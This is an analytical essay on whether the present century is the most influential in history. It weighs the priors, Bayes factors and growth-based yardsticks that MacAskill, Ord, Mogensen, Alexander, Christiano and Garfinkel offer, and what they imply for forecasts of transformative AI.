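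DeBoer, drawing on the economist Robert Gordon, says that ordinary life changed much more between 1870 and 1970 than it has since. An American who traveled from 1910 to 1960 would find running water, electric light, refrigerators, cars and antibiotics in places that had lacked them, while one who traveled from 1960 to 2010 would find better versions of things they already knew. Roots of Progress' *Clarifications on tech stagnation* adds that this kind of stagnation means a slowdown from the peak of about a hundred years ago, and that growth is still faster than it was before the Industrial Revolution. DeBoer's comparison ends in 2010, so it isn't evidence about what recent AI will do. If he is right, the extraordinary century was the one before ours, which would support doubts that this century is special but count against the view that all of history is ordinary.

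Karnofsky accepts part of this. He told Patel that, judged by growth, this century "looks less special than the last one or two". But in the same answer he went from calling ours one of the 80 fastest-growing centuries to calling it "one of the 80 most important centuries". The arithmetic about atoms supports only the claim about growth. To show that the century is also important, he needs a reason to think that fast growth gives people more control over the long-term future.

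There may be such a reason, because fast growth brings new weapons and institutions that can do permanent damage or good. But that reason is stronger in some futures than in others. In Patel's simmer, fifty more inventions on the scale of the computer could undo whatever we did with ours. In a plateau under a permanent world government, the founders of that government would be enormously influential, but they might not found it until the year 4000.

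The shrinking population is a harder case. If births keep falling by a quarter every generation, only about 17 billion more people will ever be born, but there could be trillions if people stop the fall. Whoever stops it will change the future as much as anyone in history has. However, even if the decline continued until the 2420s, there would be about 3.5 million births a year and a few hundred million people, roughly as many as lived in the time of the Roman Empire, and they could reverse it. Our generation would therefore share this important opportunity with a dozen later ones.

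Patel also said in the podcast that he couldn't see why a strange growth rate should affect anyone's estimate of when a particular technology will arrive. Karnofsky replied that growth has accelerated for thousands of years, possibly because of the loop between people and ideas, and could accelerate again if something restored that loop. This links the growth record to AI, but only by indicating how much would change if machines could do the work of researchers. Judging whether anyone can build such machines this century requires evidence about AI, which the number of atoms in the galaxy and the number of births don't provide.

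## Choosing a prior for living at a decisive time

Fast growth makes our era unusual, but Karnofsky set out to answer a doubt about its influence. MacAskill stated that doubt most carefully, first in a 2019 forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, and then in the chapter that mentions Li Si. He measures the influence of a time by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a fixed amount of resources directly at that time, rather than investing them for later. He chose this definition to work out whether people who care about the distant future should give money now or save it. A sum that earns 5% a year above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so giving now makes sense only if the present offers unusually good opportunities.

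Influence in this sense requires knowledge as well as opportunity. A hunter-gatherer whose choices happened to shape all later history wouldn't count as influential, because nobody at the time could have known which choices mattered. MacAskill tests the claim that, out of the astronomical number of people who will ever live, we are among the very most influential. He suggests reading "very most" as the top million.

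### The odds against any one generation

MacAskill starts from the self-sampling assumption, which Bostrom named. Under this rule, before considering any evidence about your own position, you reason as if you had been picked at random from all the people who ever live. If m people out of n have some property, your prior probability of being one of them is m/n. A Scot's prior chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland is therefore 100 in 5.4 million.

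To apply the rule to influence, he estimates how many people there will be:

1. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or 10 million centuries. With only a billion people per century, that makes 10^16 people.
2. If people also settle 0.1% of the Milky Way's stars, that is 100 million stars with 10^16 people each, or 10^24 in all. This is a trillion trillion.
3. The prior chance of being among the million most influential is then 10^6 ÷ 10^24, or one in a million trillion. Being dealt a royal flush three times in a row is about as likely.
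4. If there are only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance is 10^6 ÷ 10^14, or one in 100 million, which is roughly the chance of winning a lottery.

MacAskill uses the milder figure, prior odds of 1 to 100 million, to work out how much evidence someone would need to believe there is a 1 in 10 chance that we live at a decisive time. Reaching that probability, or posterior odds of 1 to 9, takes a Bayes factor of about 11 million, which he rounds to 10 million. A good randomized trial has a Bayes factor of about 3. He says the arguments for a decisive era are informal and few outsiders have examined them closely, so he sees no reason to give them three million times the weight of such a trial.

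He also considers a weaker claim, that we are among the most influential people who will live in the next 1,000 years, which avoids the astronomical odds that come from comparing ourselves with everyone who will ever live. This may be the more practical comparison, since nobody can count on passing money much further than that. If 100 billion people live in that time, the prior is 1 in 100,000, and the believer still needs a Bayes factor of about 11,000. In a forum post, *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, Ben Snodin answered by counting periods instead of people. If the best time to spend is some 20-year stretch within the next 1,000 years, the prior chance that we live in it is 1 in 50, and a Bayes factor of about 5 raises that to 1 in 10.

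### Why an ordered deck is suspicious

People often have good reason to believe things that were extremely improbable beforehand. If someone shuffles a pack and deals out all 52 cards, the chance of getting that exact sequence was about 1 in 10^68, but anyone who sees the cards should still believe they came out in that order. MacAskill compares this with a pack that comes out in perfect order, suit by suit, from the two to the ace. A proper shuffle is equally likely to produce either sequence, but the ordered one has another possible explanation, which is that nobody shuffled the pack. If an unshuffled pack is always in order, and a dealer forgets to shuffle just one time in 1,000, then an ordered pack is about 10^65 times more likely to come from a forgotten shuffle than from a proper one.

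MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" if it is improbable and bad reasoning could easily lead people to believe it. He considers the belief that one's own time is decisive fishy in this sense. Besides the salience of present events, he notes that people who want the world to do more about extinction, himself included, would be glad if others thought the risk was high, and this may lead them to overstate it. In the 2019 post he added that people have often feared new technologies, such as trains, bicycles and genetically modified crops, more than was warranted, though he admitted that these examples were only anecdotes.

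If we live at the most influential time, we would almost certainly see evidence that seems to show it. If we don't, MacAskill guesses that we would still see such evidence 1% of the time, which would be right if people in only one of the last hundred centuries had strong-seeming reasons to think their time decisive. The Bayes factor is then 100. He thinks the 1% estimate favors the hypothesis, since the founding of several world religions, the Reformation, the Industrial Revolution and the world wars might all have looked decisive to people who lived through them. If people in seven of the last hundred centuries had such reasons, the factor drops to 14. In 2019 his final probability that we live at the most influential time was between 0.1% and 1%, a range he said felt "very made-up and very unstable".

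The required Bayes factor of 10 million is easier to understand as an error rate. For a person to move from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10, people like them who live in ordinary times must wrongly conclude that their time is decisive no more than once in 11 million cases. Nobody has shown close to that reliability in judging the long-run importance of events. A lottery winner faces the same prior odds but can still believe they won, because people very rarely misread a few numbers several times in a row.

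With a more realistic error rate, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. If the Bayes factor is 100, a prior of 1 in 100 million becomes a posterior of 1 in a million, a prior of 1 in 1,000 becomes 9%, and a prior of 1 in 20 becomes 84%. Critics of the argument have therefore focused on the prior.

### Averaging over short and long futures

In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen thinks that the argument tests the wrong claim. He points out that Parfit thought our era decisive because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version assumes that humanity survives and fills many star systems. If we knew that version to be true, we would know that extinction wasn't coming, and preventing it would no longer be urgent. Mogensen suggests saying only that the expected number of future people is astronomical, which someone can believe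 while still thinking there is a serious chance that humanity will soon die out.

It is tempting to calculate the prior by dividing one by the expected number, and the 2019 post did this. MacAskill gave civilization a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which makes an expected total of at least a million centuries, and took the prior for this century to be 1 in a million. Mogensen shows why the method fails. Let N be the number of people who are alive or still to come, counted in millions. For any particular value of N, the self-sampling assumption sets the chance of being among the top million at 1/N. The overall prior is the average of these chances, weighted by how likely each value of N is:

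prior = sum of (1/N) × Pr(N) = E(1/N)

E is the expected value, and E(1/N) can be very different from 1/E(N). In his example, the 7.7 billion people now alive have a 10% chance of being the last generation. The other 90% of the probability can go to MacAskill's figure of a trillion trillion.

| Future | Probability | N, in millions | Chance of being in the top million | Contribution to the prior |
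|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ours is the last generation | 10% | 7,700 | 1 in 7,700 | 1 in 77,000 |
| A trillion trillion people | 90% | 10^18 | 10^-18 | 9 × 10^-19 |

The expected value of N is 9 × 10^17, so 1/E(N) is about one in a million trillion. E(1/N) is about 1 in 77,000, thirteen orders of magnitude higher. The two differ because long futures dominate the average of N, just as the few optimistic cases dominated the average number of alien civilizations, while short futures dominate the average of 1/N.

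Almost all of the new prior comes from the case in which nobody comes after us. In that case, a million of the 7.7 billion people now alive must be the most influential of those who remain, so being one of them is no great surprise. The chance that we are among the most influential *and* have a vast future ahead is still about 10^-18. In a March 2020 correction to the post, MacAskill said he had meant to test this combined claim, because people who believe in a time of perils or a coming value lock-in think it is probably true if we act wisely. Mogensen's correction therefore makes it reasonable to believe that we face a decisive danger, but it doesn't support the belief that we will survive it and found a galactic civilization.

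The correction also has the uncomfortable consequence that a person in this example who learned they were in the top million should conclude, by odds of more than ten trillion to one, that theirs was the last generation. This resembles the doomsday argument, which infers a short future from how few people have lived so far. MacAskill avoids this consequence because he also accepts the self-indication assumption, the rule that your existence makes worlds with more people more likely, in proportion to their population. Under both rules, each future gets a weight proportional to N and a chance of 1/N, so the N's cancel and the prior returns to 1/E(N). The thirteen orders of magnitude depend on accepting the first rule without the second.

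MacAskill's other argument, which doesn't depend on any prior, is that influence has grown over time because knowledge has. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and had no idea how long humanity might last or how to help its distant future, so we should wish that this person had passed money on to us instead of spending it. Our descendants will probably think the same about us. Mogensen replies that this argument starts by assuming we are more influential than every earlier generation, which is improbable under the self-sampling assumption. With 100 billion people born so far, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100,000.

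Mogensen also finds it odd to say that later people have more influence, when earlier people shaped the world that later people live in. MacAskill can say this only because he counts many of those effects as investment, and his distinction between investing and spending is puzzling. Persuading others to become altruists counts as investment, while founding a religion whose values last for centuries seems to count as spending.

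### A prior that falls over time

In a comment under the 2019 post, Toby Ord wrote that the prior "actually does most of the work" in the argument and that a uniform prior was wrong. The events that could make a century decisive, such as extinction or a permanent lock-in of values, can happen only once. Such an event is less likely to happen in a later century because it may already have happened.

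If the chance per century were known and constant, the decline would be exponential. Nobody knows the chance, so Ord uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an event hasn't happened in n periods, its chance of happening in the next one is 1/(n + 2) under Laplace's rule. Ord prefers a variant that gives 1/(2n + 2). It is based on what statisticians call the Jeffreys prior, which treats very high and very low chances as more likely than middling ones. Our species has existed for at least 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a decisive event this century is about 1 in 2,000 under Laplace's rule and 1 in 4,000 under the variant.

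Ord then measures history in lives instead of centuries, because far more people are alive now than in most earlier centuries, so more can happen. He estimates that about a twentieth of everyone ever born is alive today. Measured in lives, the next lifetime is therefore equal to a twentieth of human history so far, which raises the chance to 5%, or 2.5% under the variant.

Ord describes this prior as giving every tenfold stretch of history an equal chance of containing the event. That's true only of the chance given that the event hasn't happened before the stretch begins, which is about 90% under Laplace's rule. The prior therefore implies the bold prediction that the decisive event will probably come before the number of people ever born has grown tenfold.

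MacAskill replied that it felt as if someone were pulling a rabbit out of a hat, and raised several objections:

- The rule goes wrong for other superlatives. The first human who ever lived would have had to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person in history, even if they knew that billions more were coming.
- The chances don't add up to one. If there will only ever be three people, the rule gives them a total chance of 3/4 of containing the most influential person, although one of them must be.
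- The answer depends on when the count begins. If it begins with the Industrial Revolution, about 250 years ago, the chance for this century is 22%. If it begins with the first mammals, about 200 million years ago, it is 1 in 2 million.
- The rule multiplies hypotheses. It gives the same probability to a lock-in of fascist values, a lock-in of Kantian values and a lock-in of any values at all, which can't be right.

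Ord accepted the first two as limits on where the rule applies. He would use it only if nobody knows how many people there will be, or if the event can happen just once, and neither is true of strength in a population of known size. To deal with the last, he would first ask how long each kind of event should take to have an even chance of happening, and then use the rule only to account for the time that has passed. Counting lives also partly answers the third. Only a small share of all births came before farming, so it hardly matters whether the count begins with our species or with the first farmers. Starting at the Industrial Revolution matters much more, because only about 17 billion people have been born since then and nearly half of them are alive now.

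His main reply was that a uniform prior leads to too strong a conclusion. If humanity dies out next century, it is no surprise that this century or the next was the most influential. So anyone nearly certain that neither is the most influential must also be nearly certain that humanity won't die out so soon, and MacAskill reached that certainty by assuming a long future at the start. I find this convincing, because nobody can learn that extinction is unlikely just by counting the people who would live if it didn't happen.

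Another commenter in the thread explained much of the disagreement with a joking example about people named Steve. The first year with a Steve probably came fairly early in history, but the year with the most Steves could come at any time. A lock-in of values is likewise a first occurrence, while the most influential time is a maximum. The two coincide only if lock-in settles everything that follows.

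By the end of the exchange, the two men disagreed less than their numbers suggest. MacAskill agreed that earlier generations should get more weight, and said it made little difference whether this was built into the prior or added afterwards as evidence. The evidence in his chapter is partly that civilization is small now, so any one person's resources are a larger share of the total than they would be in a galaxy full of people. A message can also reach everyone at once, and technology is advancing quickly, which makes it more likely that people will soon invent whatever turns out to be critical. He concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but he doesn't think these reasons single out our century.

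### Years, lives or growth

Ord's answer rose a hundredfold when he switched from counting centuries to counting lives, and a public argument in 2024 depended on the same choice. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, DeBoer asked how likely it was that the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had warned of an AI revolution, lived in the most important period of human history. He assumed that our species was 250,000 years old and would last another 50,000, and that Harari would live to 100. He calculated that Harari's life would cover 0.33% of that span, but 100 years out of 300,000 is 0.033%. He concluded that people should assume they don't live at a particularly important time, and that anyone who says otherwise needs extraordinary evidence.

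The blogger Scott Alexander, whom deBoer had named among the offenders, replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that the method failed a simple test. Alexander thought humanity had come closest to destroying itself in 1983, during deBoer's lifetime, when a Soviet missile-warning system gave a false alarm. If dangers were spread evenly over 300,000 years, such timing would be a remarkable coincidence. A better explanation is that nuclear war was impossible before people invented nuclear weapons. Alexander distinguished three measures, each for a different kind of event.

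| Yardstick | Share in one modern lifetime | Events it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 0.033% | Asteroid strikes, which happen whatever people do |
| People ever born | 7% | The birth of the greatest playwright, since each person is a new chance |
| Growth in output | 15–20% | Inventions, and the dangers they create |

For his last measure, Alexander counts proportional growth, so that each doubling of output has the same weight. World output roughly tripled during deBoer's life, from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year, which Alexander estimates was 20% of all the growth there has ever been. Using productivity instead, he gets about 15%, which he takes as the chance that the most exciting invention so far came within deBoer's lifetime. There have been two economic changes on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so he doubles the figure and puts the chance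 of another in our lifetimes at about 30%. As a rough check, he notes that the Industrial Revolution was only three or four lifetimes ago.

These figures are less certain than they look. A tripling is 20% of all growth only if the count starts when the world already produced about $500 billion a year, because output has grown about 240-fold from that point. Since the dawn of farming, when perhaps 5 million people each lived on the equivalent of about $1,000 a year, output has grown about 24,000-fold, and the tripling is 11% of that growth. Measuring the chance of a revolution by growth that earlier revolutions caused is also somewhat circular. A sensible range for another change of that size within a lifetime might be 10–30%, and the top of that range is still a thousand times deBoer's corrected figure.

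DeBoer's question includes the future, but Alexander's shares count only the past. If the economy could double another 233 times before it reached one of today's world economies per atom in the galaxy, a lifetime with one tripling would contain about 0.6% of all growth, past and future. The share of people alive today would fall even further if trillions were still to come. Alexander saw this difficulty in the case of an apocalypse. If the world ended tomorrow, 7% of everyone who ever lived would have been right to expect the end in their lifetime, but he admitted that this isn't the probability that the world will end, which he didn't know how to calculate. Ord's falling prior is one way to calculate that probability.

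In *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, deBoer answered that we are by definition more likely to live in ordinary times than extraordinary ones, and that our minds are built to exaggerate our own importance. He added that, by Alexander's argument, people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had as much reason as we do to think their times were extraordinary. He also noted that growth has slowed since about 1970.

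DeBoer's first point is compatible with Alexander's numbers, since a 30% chance of an extraordinary event leaves a 70% chance of none. The slowdown is already part of the difference between Alexander's 20% and 15% figures. The point about earlier decades helps Alexander more than it hurts him, because by deBoer's own account the century after 1870 transformed daily life more than any other, so an American in 1870 who expected such a transformation would have been right. The remaining point, about bias, repeats the fishiness argument. It has force, but against a prior of 10% or more it only reduces the weight of the evidence and can't make the conclusion absurd.

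### Whether any moment can be typical

DeBoer took the name of his principle from astronomy, where the Copernican principle holds that we don't occupy a privileged place in the universe. Ćirković and Balbi (2019) argue in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time* that the principle applies to locations in space but not in time. On large scales the universe looks much the same everywhere, so astronomers can calculate an average and compare any region with it. But the universe changes as it ages, and nobody can average over a future they haven't seen.

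Ćirković and Balbi use star formation as an example of why the present may not be typical. At the present rate, most nearby spiral galaxies would use up their gas in less than 3 billion years, and this estimate hardly changes when they model gas recycled from old stars and fresh gas arriving from outside. Time may then go on forever without new stars, in which case the average rate of star formation over all time is zero and any era with new stars, including ours, is untypical. Observers could also live after star formation ends, because small red stars can burn for up to 10 trillion years. Ćirković and Balbi compare calling the present typical to leaving a football match at half-time because the score so far seems typical enough, except that we may have seen far less than half of the match.

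They think we can't say whether our time is special unless we limit the comparison to a period when the relevant conditions stay fairly uniform, and know something about how those conditions change. This is a good rule for choosing among Alexander's yardsticks. Counting in years works for asteroids, because the rate of large impacts has changed little in 300,000 years, but not for inventions, because people in one modern decade invent more than their ancestors did in ten thousand years.

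The objection only partly applies to MacAskill, because he never averages over time. He considers each possible total population separately and asks how likely a person is to be among its most influential members. But he still treats everyone in that population as equally likely to be influential. Ćirković and Balbi's rule allows this only if influence doesn't depend on when a person lives, and MacAskill himself says it does.

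The choice of prior therefore depends on the claim, and the word "decisive" covers at least three:

| Claim | Reasonable prior |
|---|---|
| A change as large as the Industrial Revolution will happen within a lifetime | 10–30% |
| A one-time event, such as extinction or a lock-in of values, will happen this century | From 1 in 4,000, counting centuries, to 5%, counting lives |
| We are among the million most influential of a trillion trillion people | One in a million trillion, before allowing for how early we live |

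The forecast of transformative AI falls under the first claim, because transformative AI by definition requires only a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, so strangeness hardly counts against it. Strangeness is a stronger objection to Karnofsky's "most important century", which needs at least the second claim, but reasonable priors vary so widely that two careful people could start a factor of 200 apart.

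### How MacAskill changed his mind

MacAskill no longer holds the view he defended in the chapter. Hanson, reviewing the 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, already took him to be claiming that the next century or so is the most important time in human history. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he had lost faith in what forecasters call the outside view, which means expecting broad trends to continue and distrusting any claim that the present is special. He had informally compared it with the inside view, which means working out how a particular process operates and accepting the conclusion even if it is strange. He thought the inside view had done better on the early spread of the coronavirus, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with proven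 records of accurate prediction, did not share many of his new views.

He also said that the evidence about AI was much better than when he first wrote. Models were doing well on tests of machine-learning research, and researchers had carefully measured how quickly computing power and efficiency were growing. One of his arguments is that the next five to ten years should bring unusually fast progress, because companies are rapidly raising investment in AI from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once.

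This change of mind is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic in the chapter. If each of his four cases were ten times more likely if the inside view is reliable than if it isn't, together they would provide a Bayes factor of 10,000, a thousandth of what he had demanded. They also test forecasts over a few years, not judgments about all of history. The evidence about AI would have to supply the rest. A Bayes factor of only 10 would take someone who started from Snodin's 1 in 50 or Ord's 5% to 17% or 34%. His new view is much easier to justify if the right prior was never as low as one in 100 million.

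In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill answers his old argument that influence keeps growing. History could settle into a lasting state even though it has been in constant flux so far. Rulers have lost control of the future because they die, their successors have different values, and their institutions decay. Advanced AI could remove all three limits, for example by enforcing a constitution indefinitely and checking itself against stored copies of the original system. If it did, people living after that point would have less influence than those living before it, however much more they knew.

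In the same essay he estimates that uncertainty about how good the long-term future will be, measured as expected variance, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. By that measure, at most two other centuries in all of history could matter as much as this one. Under the self-sampling assumption, the prior chance of living in one of the three most important of 10 million centuries is 3 in 10 million.

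By January 2026, MacAskill was comparing years instead of centuries. He and Mia Taylor ask in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which they describe as a rough research note, whether people today could do the most good if AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. They think work to prevent an AI takeover probably has the most effect if this happens in two to ten years, and work to improve the future in other ways has the most effect if it takes longer than ten. One advantage of a longer wait is that money and trained researchers have time to accumulate. MacAskill gave the same reason in 2019 for saving resources for a more influential time.

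## Working out what a strange era says about this century

MacAskill gets his odds by comparing each of us with everyone who will ever live, which leaves out something we know about ourselves. If humanity has a vast future, we live near the very beginning of it, and almost nobody else ever will. In 2020 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to MacAskill that nearly all the improbability lies in being so early. Someone who already accepts that we are this early needs to accept little further improbability to believe that our time is also decisive.

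### What it costs to be decisive as well as early

Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far, and Shlegeris supposes that about 10 billion of them are alive today. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is 1 in 10 trillion. The chance of being among the 10 billion most influential is 1 in 100 trillion, which is only ten times smaller. So anyone who demands extraordinary evidence that our time is decisive should demand almost as much evidence that it is early. Shlegeris says that if they apply the odds strictly, they should conclude that the future is short or that we are badly mistaken about our place in it. They have no grounds for accepting that we are early while insisting that early people don't matter much.

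A commenter named Lukas turned this into a short calculation:

chance that an early person is highly influential = share of highly influential people who are early × (number of highly influential people ÷ number of early people)

With 10 billion highly influential people and 100 billion early ones, the final ratio is 1/10. The total number of people who will ever live cancels out, so the answer is the same whether that total is a trillion trillion or 10^100.

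The factor of ten is a minimum, because it assumes that all the most influential people live early. If half of them do, an early person's chance of being one of them is 1 in 20, and if 2% do, it is 1 in 500. If influence doesn't depend on when people live, the chance stays at 1 in 100 trillion. Shlegeris has therefore shown that the answer depends on how influence changes over time, which we can think about without counting the people of the far future, but not that an early time is probably decisive.

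He gives several reasons to expect early people to have more influence. A small population on one planet can die out, for instance after a volcanic eruption. Once people have spread between galaxies, most of them will live in places that can never affect one another again, so no disaster could reach them all. Technology may also make extinction possible before it makes extinction preventable. He suggests judging these reasons as if we didn't know which period we lived in. They then look like plausible claims about how civilizations develop, and the surprising thing is that we live so early.

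MacAskill agreed that our earliness is a very large reason to raise the probability that we are influential, though he thought Ord's falling prior gave early people too much weight. His main reason to lower that probability was that knowledge accumulates. He also wanted to count all conscious beings instead of only humans, which would make us less early. He found it striking that, for someone who believes in a decisive era, being early supports that belief far more strongly than the familiar arguments about when AI will arrive.

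A person can be unsure how influence changes over time and still get a fairly high chance of being among the most influential people. Suppose they give 90% to the view that influence is spread evenly over everyone who ever lives, and 10% to the view that one in five of the most influential people live among the first 100 billion. On the second view, an early person's chance is 1 in 50, so the overall chance is about 0.2%. Lukas made the same point about mixtures of views in general, and MacAskill strongly agreed.

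Another commenter thought the exercise was more confusing than helpful. Bacteria have outnumbered humans on Earth by more than 10^24 to one, but nobody demands astronomical evidence before believing that they are human. We also know which century we live in, so the commenter thought we should simply ask what could happen in it. This is a good reason not to be impressed by large numbers alone, but deciding how likely this century's events are to settle the future still takes either evidence or a more modest prior.

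### Christiano's three hypotheses

Under Karnofsky's essay, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led alignment work at OpenAI, explained how the claim about wildness changes the argument. Before it, he said, people were choosing between two hypotheses: that the argument for a decisive time is mistaken, or that we live in one. Now they have three:

- The argument that we live in a wild time is mistaken.
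- We do live in a wild time, but the argument that it is the decisive one is mistaken.
- We live in the decisive time.

Christiano thought a wild time was almost as improbable in advance as the decisive one. The middle hypothesis therefore requires both an improbable time and a flawed argument, while each of the others requires only one of these. A skeptic should therefore look for the error in the case for a wild time, which realistically means doubting that the stars are real or that people can spread to them. Doubts about AI timelines, or about our ability to influence the future, don't help much. He added that most people would react very differently if told that good skeptical reasoning rules out the stars than if told that it rules out our being the most influential people ever.

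An example with invented numbers shows when this works. Suppose the future lasts 10 million centuries. The prior chance of living in the 10,000 years that contain the decisive century is then 1 in 100,000, and for the decisive century itself it is 1 in 10 million. Suppose also that if the case about AI is wrong, it still has a 1% chance, MacAskill's guess, of looking as strong as it does, and that the two cases go wrong independently.

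| How often the case for a wild time would look this strong if it were wrong | That case is wrong | Wild time, but another century is decisive | This century is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 time in 100,000 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 time in 10 million | 0.5% | 50% | 50% |

Christiano is right that the reliability of the case for a wild time makes an enormous difference. But the middle hypothesis, that we live in a wild time but outside the decisive century, is only "lame", as he put it, if the wild period is short or the evidence about this particular century is very good. Choosing one century out of a hundred divides the probability by 100, which exactly cancels the evidence about AI. If the case about AI would mislead people 7% of the time, the middle hypothesis becomes seven times as likely as living in the decisive century.

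He also makes the skeptic's task sound harder than it is. Humanity might be able to reach the stars but die out first, so a skeptic doesn't have to dispute the astronomy or the rocketry. But the odds of 1 in 10 million assume a long future and don't apply if the skeptic expects early extinction.

### From ten thousand years to one century

Garfinkel's version is the easiest to work through. He first asked how likely it is that the most consequential century in history falls within the next 10,000 years. The chance looks tiny in advance, but he thought there were obviously strong reasons to take the idea seriously, and that a reasonable person should give it at least 20%. He then asked how likely it is to be this century if it does fall within that period. Ten thousand years contain 100 centuries, so he suggested 1 in 100. The new prior is

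0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, or 1 in 500

The next step is to multiply the odds by a Bayes factor for the specific evidence about AI.

| Bayes factor of the evidence about AI | Starting from 1 in 500 | Starting from 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 1 in a million |
| 50 | 9% | 1 in 200,000 |
| 100 | 17% | 1 in 100,000 |

An even spread over the Earth's next billion years gives the claim a prior of 1 in 10 million. Evidence that scientists would call decisive raises that only to about 1 in 100,000. The same evidence raises Garfinkel's prior of about 1 in 500 to about 1 in 6, the minimum that Karnofsky's 2021 estimates imply when multiplied together. Getting from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 6 requires multiplying the odds by about 2 million. Garfinkel's two steps supply a factor of 20,000, and the evidence about AI must supply the remaining 100.

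Those 20,000 come almost entirely from judgment. The next table shows how the answer changes with the two numbers, assuming a Bayes factor of 50.

| Chance that the decisive century is coming soon | If so, 1 in 1,000 that it is this one | If so, 1 in 100 | If so, 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 2.4% | 20% |
| 20% | 1% | 9% | 51% |
| 50% | 2.4% | 20% | 72% |

All three columns can be defended. The 1 in 1,000 fits Karnofsky's conservative view, in which expansion may take 100,000 years, because that period contains a thousand centuries. The 1 in 100 follows if every century in the next 10,000 years is equally likely to contain the decisive event. The 1 in 10 fits Ord's rule if we count lives. About 115 billion people have lived without a decisive event. If births continue at 130 million a year, Laplace's rule gives the event a 10% chance in the next century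 and a 92% chance in the next hundred centuries, so this century has a ninth of the total probability. If we count centuries instead, it has about 1 in 95, which is nearly Garfinkel's figure.

The 20% is harder to estimate. Someone who gives settlement of the galaxy a 40% chance, and thinks there is an even chance that its course will be fixed within 10,000 years, gets 20%. Someone who follows Thorstad in distrusting ambitious claims about the far future might say 1%, and would need a Bayes factor of about 2,000 instead of 100 to reach 1 in 6. A high risk of extinction doesn't necessarily justify a smaller number. Ord puts total existential risk over the next century at 1 in 6, or about 1 in 15 without the part that comes from AI. If the risk of extinction stayed at even 1 in 15 per century, humanity would almost certainly die out within 10,000 years, which would put the decisive event within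 Garfinkel's period if extinction counts as that event.

The 20% must also be independent of the evidence about AI. Karnofsky expects fast expansion largely because he expects AI to speed up science, so a reader who takes the 20% from him and then multiplies by a Bayes factor for AI progress counts the same reasons twice. It is safer to ask what one would have estimated in, say, 1990, knowing about rockets, nuclear weapons, economic growth and the empty galaxy. Both 20% and 5% are defensible on that basis, and the difference changes the answer fourfold.

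### Some futures are less wild than others

On Karnofsky's chart, space exploration starting in 100 years looks the same as space exploration starting in 100,000 years, but several readers still found one stranger than the other. A commenter posting as Ardenlk said that a start after 100,000 years would definitely be less wild, and that this might be enough to persuade someone of the conservative view. Garfinkel described a future in which self-copying robots leave Earth at nearly the speed of light, enclose the galaxy's stars and power octillions of digital minds, all starting within thirty years. The same events starting a few hundred years from now felt much less wild to him, as did a future in which none of this happens and humanity dies out within a million years. If wildness is evidence at all, he said, it could matter a lot that one future is ten times wilder than another, although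 he wasn't sure how to measure wildness.

If we were certain that the decisive century lay within the next 10,000 years, it would take a Bayes factor of about 100 to give this century even odds of being the one. For the next 100,000 years, it would take about 1,000. Moving from a conservative view to Karnofsky's would require evidence of this strength. He asked only that nobody impose an "inordinate burden of proof" on the move. A factor of 100 is not inordinate compared with MacAskill's 10 million, but it is still equivalent to about four independent trials that each just reach statistical significance, all pointing the same way.

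The fishiness argument also keeps much of its force at this stage. Garfinkel pointed out that "the decisive time will come in my lifetime" and "it will come between 100,000 and 200,000 years from now" are psychologically very different beliefs. Vanity, excitement and the vividness of current events all bias people toward the first. Showing that the next 10,000 years are special therefore doesn't make people more reliable when they single out their own century. If these errors are common enough to limit the Bayes factor to 14, one of the values that follow from MacAskill's guesses, Garfinkel's prior rises to only about 3%.

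### Whether the era makes transformative AI more likely

Spencer Becker-Kahn, who read drafts of Karnofsky's series as a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised a different objection. He accepts that a known fact can make a seemingly improbable claim probable, but the fact has to bear on the claim. Karnofsky lists ways in which our time is unusual, such as an economic growth rate that can't last another 80 centuries, without showing that a century with fast growth is more likely to produce transformative AI. Becker-Kahn thinks this leaves readers with a general sense that anything could happen in so special a time.

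The empty galaxy illustrates his point. We would see the same sky whether transformative AI arrived in 2060 or 2460, so the sky gives a Bayes factor of 1 between those dates. It can make it more believable that a decisive century lies ahead, and so reduce the penalty for saying that we live near one, but it isn't evidence about what technology will be involved or when it will arrive.

Economic growth does bear on the question, although Karnofsky didn't develop the connection in the passage that Becker-Kahn criticized. If inventions come in proportion to growth, as Alexander assumed, a century of 2% growth should bring about twenty times as many as a century of 0.1% growth. That much growth multiplies output about sevenfold, which is a fifth of the proportional growth since farming began. Without other evidence, any given major technology is therefore more likely to come from this century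 than from almost any century before 1800. This reasoning applies equally to fusion power, artificial wombs and AI, so it can't replace evidence about AI itself.

Karnofsky gave his fullest answer in *Forecasting transformative AI*, his essay on the burden of proof. He begins with the skeptic's strongest number, a prior below 1 in 10 million, and says it comes close to capturing what used to be his own biggest hesitation. He replies that this is plainly not an average century, even before considering AI. Elsewhere in the series he puts the chance that this is the most important century at 15–30%. His starting probability is about a hundred times lower, so it would be roughly 0.15–0.3%, and Garfinkel's two steps give the same result.

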